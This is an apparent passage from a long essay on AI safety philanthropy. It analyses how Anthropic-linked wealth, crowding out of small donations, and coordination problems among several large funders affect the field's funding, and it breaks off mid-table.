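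The effective number of funders matters to groups that Coefficient turns down. Suppose five other funders each have a one-in-five chance of supporting such a group. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five follow one adviser, it is 20%. The 67% figure assumes that the funders' opinions are unrelated, which is unlikely in a field this small, so the true chance lies between the two.

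Advisers still do some good that these numbers leave out. Without them, some donors would leave their money idle in a DAF, which adds nothing to the field's independence. An employee who gives $2 million a year through Coefficient at least increases total giving, and may start choosing grants personally after a few years. Delegation is most harmful when it replaces a donor's own careful choices.

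### Fortunes that depend on one share price

Anthropic's founders, its staff and some established AI safety funders all own the company's stock. Each founder holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), so their fortunes move almost in step. According to Cameron, employees held around 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion shares or similar awards before the listing. These were worth nearly $250 billion at the $83 listing price and more than $270 billion at the first day's close of $97.17.

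The next day the stock closed at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That 8.5% fall cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, more than Coefficient has granted in its history. Donors don't change their grants after one bad day, but a fall lasting a year or two would probably affect their budgets.

#### Tallinn's stake

Jaan Tallinn had been funding AI safety work for years when Dario Amodei asked him to invest in Anthropic in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). He was then a second source of money for the field, separate from Moskovitz, but his fortune now depends mostly on Anthropic. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka* reports that the newspaper's 2026 rich list valued his assets at more than €10 billion, most of it in Anthropic. Raivo Sormunen,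 one of the list's compilers, said Tallinn's position next year would depend on Anthropic's share price.

By the time of the listing, the estimate had risen to €15.5 billion (about $18 billion), according to Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026). The newspapers' figures cover Tallinn's whole fortune, so they do not give an exact value for his Anthropic stake.

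Tallinn could become a far larger funder without anyone new entering the field. His evaluators recommended $34 million of grants in 2025, about 0.2% of his fortune at the listing price. Giving away 5% of it a year would come to roughly $900 million, close to what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026. His fund planned to give far less in 2026.

#### Moskovitz and Tuna's stake

The best published figure for Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake is $500 million. Coacci reported in November 2025 that the couple had moved a stake of that value into a nonprofit vehicle, which would reinvest the returns. A spokesperson did not identify the nonprofit. The filings collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* do not identify it either, because the latest, which lists $7.94 billion of total assets, covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. The public therefore does not know who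 controls the stake.

The stake must be worth much more now if the nonprofit has kept it. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $60 billion in January 2025 to $183 billion that September, and it is unclear which share price the $500 million estimate reflects. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth about $12.5 billion if the estimate used the January price, or $4.1 billion if it used September's. Both figures are somewhat too high because Anthropic has since issued new shares, which reduces earlier investors' percentages.

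Coacci put the couple's personal fortune at $10 billion, with another $10 billion in Good Ventures. On those figures, the Anthropic stake is probably between a sixth and two-fifths of everything they could give. Most of the rest comes from Facebook, now Meta, and from Asana, the software company Moskovitz founded later. Good Ventures would therefore lose a smaller share of its wealth than Anthropic's founders would if Anthropic's shares fell. But Meta has also invested heavily in AI, so an industry-wide slump could reduce the value of the couple's other holdings too.

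### What a fall in the shares would do

If donors spend a fixed percentage of their assets each year, the cut to the field's funding is easy to calculate:

cut = (share of funding that depends on the stock) × (fall in its price)

Suppose that 80% of a field's money depends on one stock and the price falls by 50%. Funding would fall by 40%, for example from $1 billion a year to $600 million, even if every donor remained just as committed. In the $3.24 billion example above, Anthropic's founders and staff supply 60% of the money, so a 50% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut funding by 30%. The cut would be 35% if OpenAI's shares also halved and the OpenAI Foundation reduced its grants to match.

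Donors can prepare for this before it happens. The table shows how several precautions would change the 40% cut.

| What donors did before the fall | Effect on the field's yearly funding |
|---|---|
| Kept all their stock | 40% cut at once |
| Sold half their stock and held the proceeds in cash | 20% cut at once |
| Based each year's grants on their average assets over three years | 13% cut in the first year, 27% in the second, 40% in the third |
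| Set aside cash equal to one year of the field's funding | No cut for two and a half years, then 40% |

Averaging and reserves only delay the full cut, unless the price recovers. The delay is useful because an organisation with two years' warning can stop hiring or look for other donors, while one that loses 40% of its income in a month may have to lay off staff. Selling early is the only precaution in the table that permanently reduces the loss, but the lock-up rules it out for most of the stock until well into 2027.

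Selling also means giving up some of the possible gain. If Anthropic's price doubled instead, funding would grow by 80% for donors who had kept all their shares and by 40% for those who had sold half. People who expect AI to advance quickly may have another reason to keep their shares. If much more powerful systems make AI companies much more valuable, safety work may be more urgent, and shareholders will have more money to pay for it. Investors use the term "mission hedging" for owning assets that gain value when the problem they want to solve gets worse.

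TNW argues nearly the opposite, that a fall in AI shares would reduce the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew stronger. Which argument is right depends on the reason for the fall. If customers bought less AI than investors hoped, development would probably slow, and a smaller safety budget would do less damage. But if the shares fell because a model caused a serious accident, demand for independent testing would rise while the money for it shrank. Donors who want to be ready for an accident should therefore hold at least some cash or unrelated investments, even if they are optimistic about Anthropic.

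A large fall in share prices could also restore Good Ventures' dominance. In the first row of the earlier table, where founders and staff choose for themselves, Good Ventures supplies 31% of AI safety funding. If shares in Anthropic and OpenAI halved and Good Ventures kept giving $1 billion, it would supply 47%. If they fell by 80%, it would supply 69%, close to its estimated share in 2025. These figures assume that Good Ventures' own fortune would not fall too, so they probably overstate its share. Still, new donors whose money comes from two companies may not keep the field's funding diverse when those companies' shares fall.

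### Shared stock and separate opinions

Owning the same stock does not make people agree about how to spend the proceeds. Tallinn, one of Anthropic's earliest investors, said of AI training that "that process needs to stop" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*), yet Anthropic's founders run a company that trains some of the most capable models in the world. A group that campaigns for a halt to training might reasonably apply to Tallinn after the founders had turned it down. Their shares may still give them all a conflict of interest when they judge such groups, but Tallinn's statement shows that this conflict doesn't determine their views.

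The Herfindahl index supports this reply. If five equal donors all lose half their wealth, each still supplies 20% of the money, so the effective number of funders stays at 5 even though the field has less money. If the five hire the same adviser, the effective number drops to 1 without any change in their wealth. A shared adviser therefore reduces the independence of grant decisions more than a shared loss of wealth does.

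Donors of moderate wealth could add independent judgment. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he sees an outsized role for midsize donors. His group studies animal welfare, but AI safety has even more potential donors of this size because so many of them work in the AI industry. Six hundred employees who each gave $1 million a year to AI safety would provide $600 million a year. If even fifty of them spent a few weekends a year judging proposals, the field would have many more independent opinions than it has now.

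Donors who judge grants independently are less help to a rejected organisation when money is short. In a good year, a group that loses its Coefficient grant might find Tallinn or an Anthropic founder willing to replace it. After a crash, those same donors would be struggling to keep up the grants they had already promised and would have less money for new applicants, so they could all turn the group down even if they disagreed about which groups deserve support.

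## What an extra donation changes when there are several large funders

A $10,000 donation to a safety organisation leaves it with $10,000 more only if nobody else changes their plans. A large funder that supports the same organisation may give it less because of the gift and spend the difference elsewhere. Part of the donation then in effect pays for the large funder's next grant, and the value of the gift depends on what that grant is. New funders from Anthropic and OpenAI will change how much a small donor's gift achieves, sometimes for the worse.

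### How a large funder offsets a small gift

Suppose an organisation needs $1 million for the year, and Coefficient Giving plans to top up its income to roughly that amount. A small donor gives $100,000, and Coefficient cuts its own grant by $80,000. The organisation is only $20,000 better off, but Coefficient has $80,000 to spend on something it would otherwise have turned down. The displacement rate is the fraction of a gift that another funder offsets by giving the same recipient less, which is 0.8 in this example.

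The value of each donated dollar is then:

effect per dollar = (1 − *d*) × *v* + *d* × *m*

Here *d* is the displacement rate, *v* is the good a dollar does at the recipient, and *m* is the good a dollar does in the next grant the large funder would make if it had more money. If *d* is 0.8, *v* is 1 and *m* is 0.6, the effect is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

Ignoring displacement would overestimate the gift's value at 1, while counting only the organisation's extra income would underestimate it at 0.2. If the funder's next grant is as good as the recipient, displacement doesn't change the gift's value. Benjamin Todd relied on this in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, which argues that small donors can roughly match a large funder's cost-effectiveness just by freeing its money, and can sometimes beat it.

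The least certain number is *m*. Coefficient claims that a dollar from outside donors does two to five times as much good as a dollar of Good Ventures' marginal grant. If that is right, *m* is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the effect of the gift is between 0.36 and 0.6.

Timing can further reduce the value of the freed money. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* models a large funder that spends its fortune evenly over many years. If very powerful AI arrives before the fortune runs out, some of the freed money will never be spent on the original problem. For instance, if the funder spreads its spending over 20 years and only the first 10 matter, half of the freed money is wasted. The effect in the earlier example falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44. The model concerned global health, but the same reasoning applies to AI safety, where many donors think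 the next few years matter most.

### Good Ventures' attempt to avoid displacement

Good Ventures faced this problem long before Anthropic existed. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways for it to support charities that thousands of smaller donors also supported:

- **Funging** (from "fungible") meant waiting until individuals had given in December, then filling whatever gap remained. Every charity would get all the money it needed, but individuals would have no reason to give, because their gifts would only reduce Good Ventures' bill.
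- **Matching** meant adding a dollar for each dollar individuals gave. This would encourage them, but their choices would then determine how much Good Ventures gave and to which charities.
- **Splitting** meant paying a fixed share of the gap whatever anyone else did.

GiveWell chose splitting for that year. It recommended that Good Ventures fully cover the most valuable needs, which came to $24.9 million, and about half of the wider group of good opportunities. The total was $44.4 million. GiveWell admitted that the 50% share was somewhat arbitrary. In a comment quoted in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped set the policy, wrote that Good Ventures' size made it more likely that its fair share was over 80%.

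Splitting prevents displacement only within a single year, when Good Ventures would not change its grant in response to a gift. Suppose a donor fills $100 of a charity's funding gap. Without that gift, the $100 need would still exist the next year, and Good Ventures would pay for half of it. It would pay for half of the remaining $50 the year after, and half of the remaining $25 the year after that. After three years it would have covered $87.50, so the gift would have added only $12.50 to the charity's total funding.

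Some needs do not wait, however. A researcher whom the charity could not afford to hire takes another job. If a fraction *x* of unmet needs disappears each year before the funder pays half of the rest, the displacement rate is:

*d* = (1 − *x*) ÷ (1 + *x*)

*d* is 0.82 when 10% of needs disappear each year and 0.33 when 50% do. The rate of 0.8 used above corresponds to about 11% of needs disappearing each year. A donor therefore displaces less money by paying for something urgent, such as a job offer that expires next month, than by adding to general reserves.

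Good Ventures dropped this policy in 2016 and began giving GiveWell's charities an amount based on its own budget and priorities. A fixed budget for a cause changes *m* more than *d*. If an outside gift leads Good Ventures to give one malaria charity less, the money goes to another charity funded from the same budget, and that charity is probably almost as good.

### When a second funder gives less

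Now suppose an Anthropic founder also supports the organisation. The founder cares about AI safety but spends most of the pledge on medical research, which the small donor values at 0.2 per dollar. If the founder reduces a grant to the organisation because of the small donor's gift, most of that gift in effect pays for medical research.

| Who gives less because of the gift | Calculation | Effect per dollar |
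|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, whose next grant is worth 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.68 |
| The founder, whose next grant is worth 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Both, by the same amount | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.52 |
| A different founder, whose next grant is worth 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.1 | 1.08 |

The recipient gets the same extra money in every row. In the last row, displacement makes the gift more valuable because the other founder knows of an even better safety project and lacks only the money to fund it.

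The marginal funder is the one that gives less because of the extra donation, and it may not be the largest. Suppose the organisation needs $10 million, Coefficient commits $6 million in January, and the founder promises in June to cover the rest. A donation in March reduces only the amount the founder gives. To estimate the donation's effect, the donor needs to know which funder decides last and what else that funder is considering funding. The organisation's fundraiser can often tell the donor who decides last, but only that funder can say what else it is considering.

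*The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual use of its funding* compares persuading two funders to move $1 million each. An excellent funder who moves it from projects worth 95 units per dollar to projects worth 105 creates 10 million units of value. A poor funder who moves it from something useless to something worth 10 units per dollar creates just as much. By the same reasoning, a small donor who frees up the excellent funder's money creates about 95 units of value per dollar, whereas one who frees up the poor funder's money creates none.

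New funders will also change *m* for the old one. If Anthropic's founders pay for many of the projects that Coefficient would have supported next, Coefficient will have to fund projects further down its list. If that lowered *m* from 0.6 to 0.4, the original gift would be worth 0.52. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argues that a very large funder is already at a serious disadvantage in spending its last dollar, compared with smaller donors of similar judgement, and that it should give some money to people it trusts and let them choose the grants. If it did, the money freed by a donation might do more good than the funder's own marginal grants.

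### The theory of full offset

Economists studied this problem in the 1980s as part of the wider question of how people fund public goods, such as reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, which benefit everyone no matter who pays. In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, Warr (1983) proved that when several people voluntarily pay for one public good, moving income between them does not change how much of it they provide in total.

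In Warr's model, each person cares about their own consumption and the total amount of the public good, but not about who paid for it. How much each person consumes therefore depends only on prices and that total. Adding up everyone's budgets gives one equation, in which the total depends on the group's combined income but not on how that income is distributed.

Suppose two funders each have $6 million, and each gives to AI safety until the field's total equals what that funder has left for other uses. Each then gives $2 million, so the field gets $4 million and each funder keeps $4 million. If $1 million moves from the second funder to the first, the first has $7 million and gives $3 million, the second has $5 million and gives $1 million, and the field still gets $4 million.

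If $3 million moves instead, the result fails. The second funder has only $3 million, less than it wants for other uses, so it stops giving. The first has $9 million and gives $4.5 million. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves the result more generally and works out what happens when people start or stop contributing. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) explains that the offset is complete only if money moves between people who already contribute and all of them still contribute afterwards. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists several surprises from the 1986 paper, including that making incomes more equal can reduce the amount of the public good. The same is true in this example, where the field gets more when one funder holds most of the money.

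#### A gift from outside

A small donor's gift differs from a transfer between funders because it brings new money into the group. In the example, if an outsider gives the field $1 million, the two funders cut their own gifts by a total of $0.67 million and spend that money on other things, so the field gains $0.33 million.

With *n* identical funders who all follow this rule, the displacement rate is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 0.5 with one funder, 0.67 with two and 0.83 with five. More large funders would therefore make each small gift add less to the field's total, because more of them would respond by cutting their own giving. The exact rates depend on the rule I gave the funders, but the direction is a reason not to assume that small donors regain their influence when other large funders join the dominant one.

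#### Funders who support several causes

Real funders choose between many public goods. Warr noted that the proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods, but later work found that a full offset can still occur if some funders link the causes by giving to more than one. In an example from Faias and colleagues, one contributor pays only for good A, one pays only for good B, and a third pays for both. When income moves from the first to the second, the third gives more to A and less to B, and both totals stay the same.

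Coefficient funds both AI safety and global health, so if an Anthropic founder gave billions to malaria prevention, Coefficient could move some of its health money to AI safety. New wealth could then help AI safety even if its owners had no interest in funding it. But Coefficient would have to treat the two causes as competing for one budget, rather than set each cause's budget separately, and Good Ventures would have to agree.

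### Why the offset is usually partial

The theory assumes that donors care only about the total given. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, added another motive, the "warm glow" people get from their own gift. A donor with this motive doesn't see someone else's dollar as a perfect substitute for their own, so they cut back by less than a dollar for each extra dollar others give. Economists call this incomplete crowding out. In Andreoni's model, moving money to more altruistic people also increases the total.

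Laboratory experiments find both patterns. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment that tested Warr's theorem directly by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. The group's total contribution did not change, as Warr predicted, but individuals adjusted their contributions by less than his theorem implies. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found that crowding out was weaker when other people gave a lot than when they gave a little. This fits Andreoni's model, although warm glow was a minor motive in their experiment.

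Most evidence from real charities concerns government grants. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined earlier estimates of how private donations change when government support rises. Donations fell in about two-thirds of the estimates and rose in the rest. An extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average in experiments, but was associated with a 6-cent increase in studies of real-world data. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* likewise finds little evidence of crowding out.

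The real-world average may hide strong crowding out, because governments often support charities that are already popular or growing. Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) tried to correct for this with data on more than 8,000 American charities. They estimated crowding out of about 75%, almost all of it because charities that received a grant put less effort into fundraising. Existing donors hardly reacted to the grant itself.

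Early gifts can also attract other money. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) ran an experiment in a University of Central Florida campaign that wrote to 3,000 households asking for money to buy computers. Some letters said that the university had already raised 10% of the cost, and others said 33% or 67%. Donations were nearly six times as large when the figure was 67% as when it was 10%. In the formula, a gift that attracts other money has a negative displacement rate.

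#### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

These numbers are a poor guide to what Coefficient will do after someone gives a safety organisation $50,000. Most donors in these studies were members of the public, who rarely know a charity's budget or its other funders. A specialist grantmaker asks for the budget, knows the other funders and often calculates the funding gap before making a grant. It also has less reason to care about warm glow, because its staff are giving away someone else's money. Displacement by expert funders is therefore probably higher than these studies suggest, and a rate of 0.8 is plausible for an organisation that Coefficient already tops up.

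Two of the findings apply more directly. A small safety organisation that receives an unexpected gift may cancel a grant application, as the charities Andreoni and Payne studied cut back on fundraising. A donor can reduce this risk by asking what the organisation would do with the money and whether it would still apply for other grants. Expert funders, particularly those who know little about a new group, may also treat other donors' support as a sign of quality, much as the Florida households seem to have done.

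If a funder limits itself to half of an organisation's budget, *d* can be −1, because each outside dollar lets the funder add another. The effect in the first example then becomes 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.4.

### Giving before the new money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of engineered pandemics, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) that small donors should give sooner because Anthropic's staff would soon be rich. He imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or give half in each year. Giving the second $100,000 now would increase this year's funding by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while giving it next year would increase that year's funding by only 1%.

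These percentages measure the good done only if extra money becomes less useful as a budget grows. If every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, as is commonly assumed, the $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next. Kaufman also favoured giving early because programmes take time to expand, so early money can prepare an organisation to use later money well. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, before Coefficient began to fund it.

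Kaufman acted on this argument in 2025. He and his wife had given away half of their income since 2014, but that year they drew on savings to give 81% (Kaufman 2026, *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*). He expects savings to be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well, so they would improve his family's life only if the world stays fairly normal. He still kept a house and retirement savings, and warned donors not to give so much that they would be destitute if they turned out to be wrong.

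#### If the money never comes

Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail or take years to list its shares. A prediction market he cited put the listing at about June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months earlier than that, at five times the $300 billion valuation he mentioned. This removes the doubt about listing, but the founders can still revoke their pledge.

The case for giving now can hold even if the new money is uncertain. Suppose that next year other donors will give either $10 million or the same $1 million as this year. If every doubling of the budget does equal good, giving the $100,000 now is better as long as the chance of $10 million exceeds about 10%. The case is much weaker if existing funding could also fall. If the alternative to $10 million is $500,000, the chance of $10 million has to exceed 55%, because a donor who has kept some money back could rescue the organisation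 if its funding fell. A donor who fears a crash in AI shares, which would hurt old and new funders together, has good reason to keep a reserve.

#### If the money comes late

Because of the lock-up, the Anthropic donors may not all be giving at their normal rate until 2028, which affects how a small donor should spread gifts. If a charity will have $1 million a year for two years before the $10 million arrives, giving it $100,000 in each year does slightly more good than giving $200,000 at once. A charity that spends the whole gift in the first year could be short of money in the second. The donor should still spend everything before the large sum arrives.

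In its 2015 post, GiveWell gave a different reason to wait. It advised Good Ventures to give only about 5% of its available capital a year at first, because its partners were still learning how to find good grants. A new donor who knows little about AI safety has the same reason to wait. Someone with years of experience in the field has much less to gain from waiting, and can also give through a fund if time is short.

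#### If the money goes elsewhere

Kaufman's ninefold advantage applies only to organisations that the new donors will support. An interpretability laboratory's funding may well grow tenfold, but a group that campaigns to stop AI training may get no increase, since many of the new donors work for companies that train AI. For that group, $100,000 would add about as much next year as this year, so the donor can decide when to give for other reasons.

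Existing funders can also affect how much an extra donation changes. Coefficient sharply increased its AI safety grants in 2026, partly to prepare organisations for the new wealth, so its grantees received the increase before Anthropic's staff could sell many shares. This fits Kaufman's advice to give in 2025 rather than 2026, even though the extra money came from an existing funder. Because of this increase, a donor in December 2026 will find fewer underfunded organisations among Coefficient's grantees than Kaufman did a year earlier.

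#### If the field can absorb far more

The last $100,000 of a $10 million budget could be as useful as the last $100,000 of a $1 million budget if the larger organisation has ten times as many good projects. The 9% and 1% would then not indicate how much good each gift does. This is realistic for a bed-net charity, which can keep buying more nets, but less so for a research group, which has to find and train people before it can use much more money. Over several years, though, laboratories can expand and new ones can start, especially if much cheaper AI research labour lets a small team run more experiments. The case for giving early is therefore strongest for work that makes later growth possible, such as training managers, and weaker for another year of funding for a large organisation.

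### Where small donors are hard to replace

A donation displaces the least money from large funders when they cannot or will not fund an opportunity, or do not know it exists. Small donors have more influence in these cases, although not every such opportunity is a good one.

#### Political gifts

American law lets each person give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and general election together, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. A founder worth $20 billion has the same limit as everyone else, and donor-advised funds cannot give to candidates at all. Kaufman (2026), in *Coming around to political donations*, concluded that donations to candidates should become his main form of giving because so little of the new wealth can replace them. He lists a $7,000 donation in March 2026 to Manny Rutinel,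 a candidate in Colorado.

As a partial substitute, rich donors can give unlimited amounts to independent groups that support a candidate. But those groups choose their own message, and a political strategist told Transformer that this is why candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first. More importantly, money may not decide the election. In 2022 Kaufman gave to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate who cared about pandemic preparedness. Flynn lost, and Kaufman judged that a lack of money was not the cause.

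Small donors also have to consider Anthropic's staff, who have salaries as well as shares. Transformer found that the median total among employees who gave directly to campaigns was $6,500. If 1,000 of them each gave one candidate the full $7,000, that candidate would receive $7 million, and another person's gift would matter much less. Donors are likely to have more influence in races the AI industry hasn't noticed yet.

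#### Advocacy groups outside the employee match

American charities may do only limited lobbying. "Social welfare" groups, known as 501(c)(4)s, can lobby without that limit, but their donors get no tax deduction, and Anthropic's employee match covers only charities. With the 3:1 match, an early employee who gives $100,000 of shares to a charity can direct $400,000. The same shares are worth $100,000 to an advocacy group, which would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. For a later hire with a 1:1 match, it would have to do more than twice as much.

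Someone outside Anthropic who gives to an advocacy group instead of a charity loses only the tax deduction. At a deduction rate of 35%, giving $100,000 to a charity costs the donor $65,000, so an advocacy group has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. A donor who claims no deduction loses nothing. Even if everyone agreed on the value of lobbying, it would therefore make sense for Anthropic staff to fund research and for other people to fund advocacy.

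This advantage has limits. Employees who have already given the maximum that Anthropic will match face the same choice as any other donor. The founders could sell shares and give the cash to any group they like, and Anthropic is already a major donor to Public First Action. A small donor adds little to a group with that kind of support, but could cover a noticeable share of the budget of a group with three staff.

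#### Very new projects

A large funder may need almost as much staff time to assess a request for $20,000 as one for $2 million, so it has good reason to neglect small requests. Friends and former colleagues of a project's founder may already know whether the project is promising. If no grantmaker would have considered the project this year, gifts from these people replace almost no other funding.

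A successful early gift can also attract much more money later, but the first donor should not take credit for all of it. Suppose a $20,000 gift gives a project a 10% chance of winning a $1 million grant, and the project would use each dollar as well as the recipient in the first example. The expected grant is $100,000. If the large funder would otherwise have spent that money on something worth 0.6 per dollar, the expected improvement is worth $40,000, twice the original gift. If the funder's next-best grant were worth 0.9 per dollar, the improvement would be worth only $10,000.

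Small donors can share the work of finding such projects. In GiveWell (2016), a staff member explained why they had considered passing their year's donations to someone who shared their values but thought differently enough to notice other opportunities. Some opportunities that interested such people did not suit Good Ventures. Someone with $5,000 and no time to look for projects could likewise pass the money to a friend who knows the field well.

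#### Groups that large funders decline

If every large funder has refused a group, a gift to it displaces no other funding, so the group keeps the full benefit. In the first example, a gift to an organisation that Coefficient tops up was worth 0.68 per dollar. The refused group is therefore the better choice if it does more than 68% as much good per dollar as that organisation.

The donor also has to ask why the funders refused. Good Ventures' refusal to fund some conservative AI policy groups is very weak evidence about their quality, since its own advisers consider them outstanding. Financial interests could explain other refusals. A comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* warns that people whose wealth depends on AI companies may be biased against campaigns to stop or pause AI development, because such campaigns could reduce the value of their shares. But a grantmaker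 may also refuse a group because the group has a poor plan or unreliable managers, and may not publish the reason.

Having more large funders will make refusals more informative if those funders decide independently. When Good Ventures supplied most of the money, a good group could go without funding because of one couple's preferences. If Coefficient, Tallinn and several Anthropic founders have each examined a group and turned it down for their own reasons, a small donor should suspect that the group has a weakness.

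## How several large funders can coordinate, and where it fails

A funder that supplies most of a field's money can decide in one budget how much each organisation gets. When there are several large funders, each has to ask or guess what the others will do. They may all wait for someone else to pay, repeat each other's checks on the same applicant, or compete to hire the same few people. Having several funders also gives harmful projects more chances to find a backer, though it does the same for good ones.

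### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Suppose two funders each think a new laboratory that costs $5 million would do $10 million worth of good. Either would pay for it alone, but each would rather the other did, and if both wait, the laboratory never opens.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In its standard form, *n* funders decide at the same time without talking. A funder that pays the cost *c* for a project worth *v* ends up with *v* − *c*. A funder that waits ends up with *v*, unless everybody else waits too. If each waits with probability *q*, paying and waiting are equally attractive when:

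*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c* ÷ *v*

If a project costs half of what it is worth to each of two funders, each waits half the time, and there is a 25% chance that nobody pays. With five funders, each waits 84% of the time, and that chance rises to 42%. Adding funders makes the project less likely to happen because each has more reason to expect another to pay.

Real funders can talk to each other, and an applicant can ask again next month, so poor coordination usually delays a grant rather than preventing it. But a delay can still end a project. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes how Coefficient Giving gave seed funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to start an organisation. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, said the grant probably would not have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly, because both researchers had other offers.

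Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to discourage donors from waiting by making matching pledges, which it pays only if others give. It matches each outside dollar at rates such as $0.50, $1 or $3. In 2025, the fund's algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such a pledge, because it counted the good that the outside money would do. But if two large funders each promise to pay only after the other's money has arrived, neither pays. They can avoid this deadlock by agreeing on fixed shares in advance, provided they can agree on what is fair.

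### Repeated checks, clashing conditions and rival offers

According to 80,000 Hours, a single request for proposals can bring in 500 projects. If five funders each read all 500, that makes 2,500 readings. Some of that repetition is useful, since a second assessor may notice a weakness that the first one missed. But asking an applicant five times for the same accounts and references mostly wastes the time of both funders and applicants.

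Funders also attach conditions to grants. 80,000 Hours lists several that grantmakers consider, such as paying for only part of a group's work or promising more money if it reaches a milestone. Conditions from different funders can conflict. A safety laboratory could not satisfy both funders if one required it to publish a model's weights and the other required it to keep them secret. By contrast, Humanity AI (2026), a grant programme on how AI affects education, work and culture, gives priority to projects that use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The OpenAI Foundation lets its community grantees choose any tool or none, so a group could accept both grants.

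Limits on each funder's share of a budget can leave a group short of money even when every funder wants to support it. If a group has only two funders and each refuses to provide more than 40% of its budget, a fifth of the budget remains unfunded.

Competition for staff is more expensive. Suppose two funders back rival laboratories that want the same ten researchers, and the bidding raises salaries from $300,000 to $400,000. The field then spends an extra $1 million a year on the same ten people. The higher salaries are worth paying only if they attract people who would otherwise have done other work, for example at an AI company.

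Funders compete for grantmakers too. Julian Hazell left Coefficient to lead AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation, and Jacob Trefethen left it for the OpenAI Foundation. Such moves give newer funders experienced staff who help them judge projects independently, but they don't increase the total number of grantmakers.

### Projects that most funders think harmful

Some proposals might do damage, such as research that reveals a technique for making dangerous models easier to build, or a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against safety laws. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that well-meaning people can carry out such projects too often because, when any member of a group can act alone, the decision rests with whoever most overestimates the project's value.

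One example of the unilateralist's curse is the publication of the hydrogen bomb's design. Perhaps four governments knew how the bomb worked by the late 1970s, and each had kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that secrecy was making the Cold War worse, so they pieced together the design and published it. The curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that whoever wins an item may have overpaid, since every other bidder thought it was worth less.

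If each of *n* funders wrongly approves a harmful project with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, then:

chance that at least one approves it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 0.1, a single funder makes the mistake 10% of the time. With five funders, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Having more funders also helps good projects. If each funder rejects a good project with probability 0.5, the project's chance of being funded rises from 50% with one funder to 97% (1 − 0.5⁵) with five.

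Moving from one funder to five therefore raises a harmful project's chances of being funded by 31 percentage points and a good project's by 47. If the two are equally common, five funders are better unless a harmful project does more than 1.5 times as much damage as a good project does good. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, that threshold rises to about 14 times. A disappointing research project falls far below it, but published instructions for making a dangerous pathogen could easily exceed it.

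Both effects shrink when funders think alike. Suppose the five share one judgement half the time and judge separately otherwise. A harmful project's chance of funding falls to 25%, and a good project's to 73%. If they always share one judgement, the figures are 10% and 50%, the same as with a single funder. If all five followed one adviser, they would protect the field from the curse, but good projects would lose the extra chance of funding that comes from having several funders.

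A single funder can also make a serious mistake with nobody to stop it. One reader of Coefficient's recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* wrote that the funder's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. People who think OpenAI has made AI safer would disagree, but the complaint shows how a field with few funders can still do harm.

#### How many funders should have to agree

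Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their evidence, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. They can also set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, where projects vary in value as much as people's estimates err, two people should each act only if a project looks at least 0.54 standard deviations better than doing nothing. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

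Funders could apply this idea by setting how many of them must approve. The table uses the same five independent funders and error rates.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may fund it | 41% | 97% |
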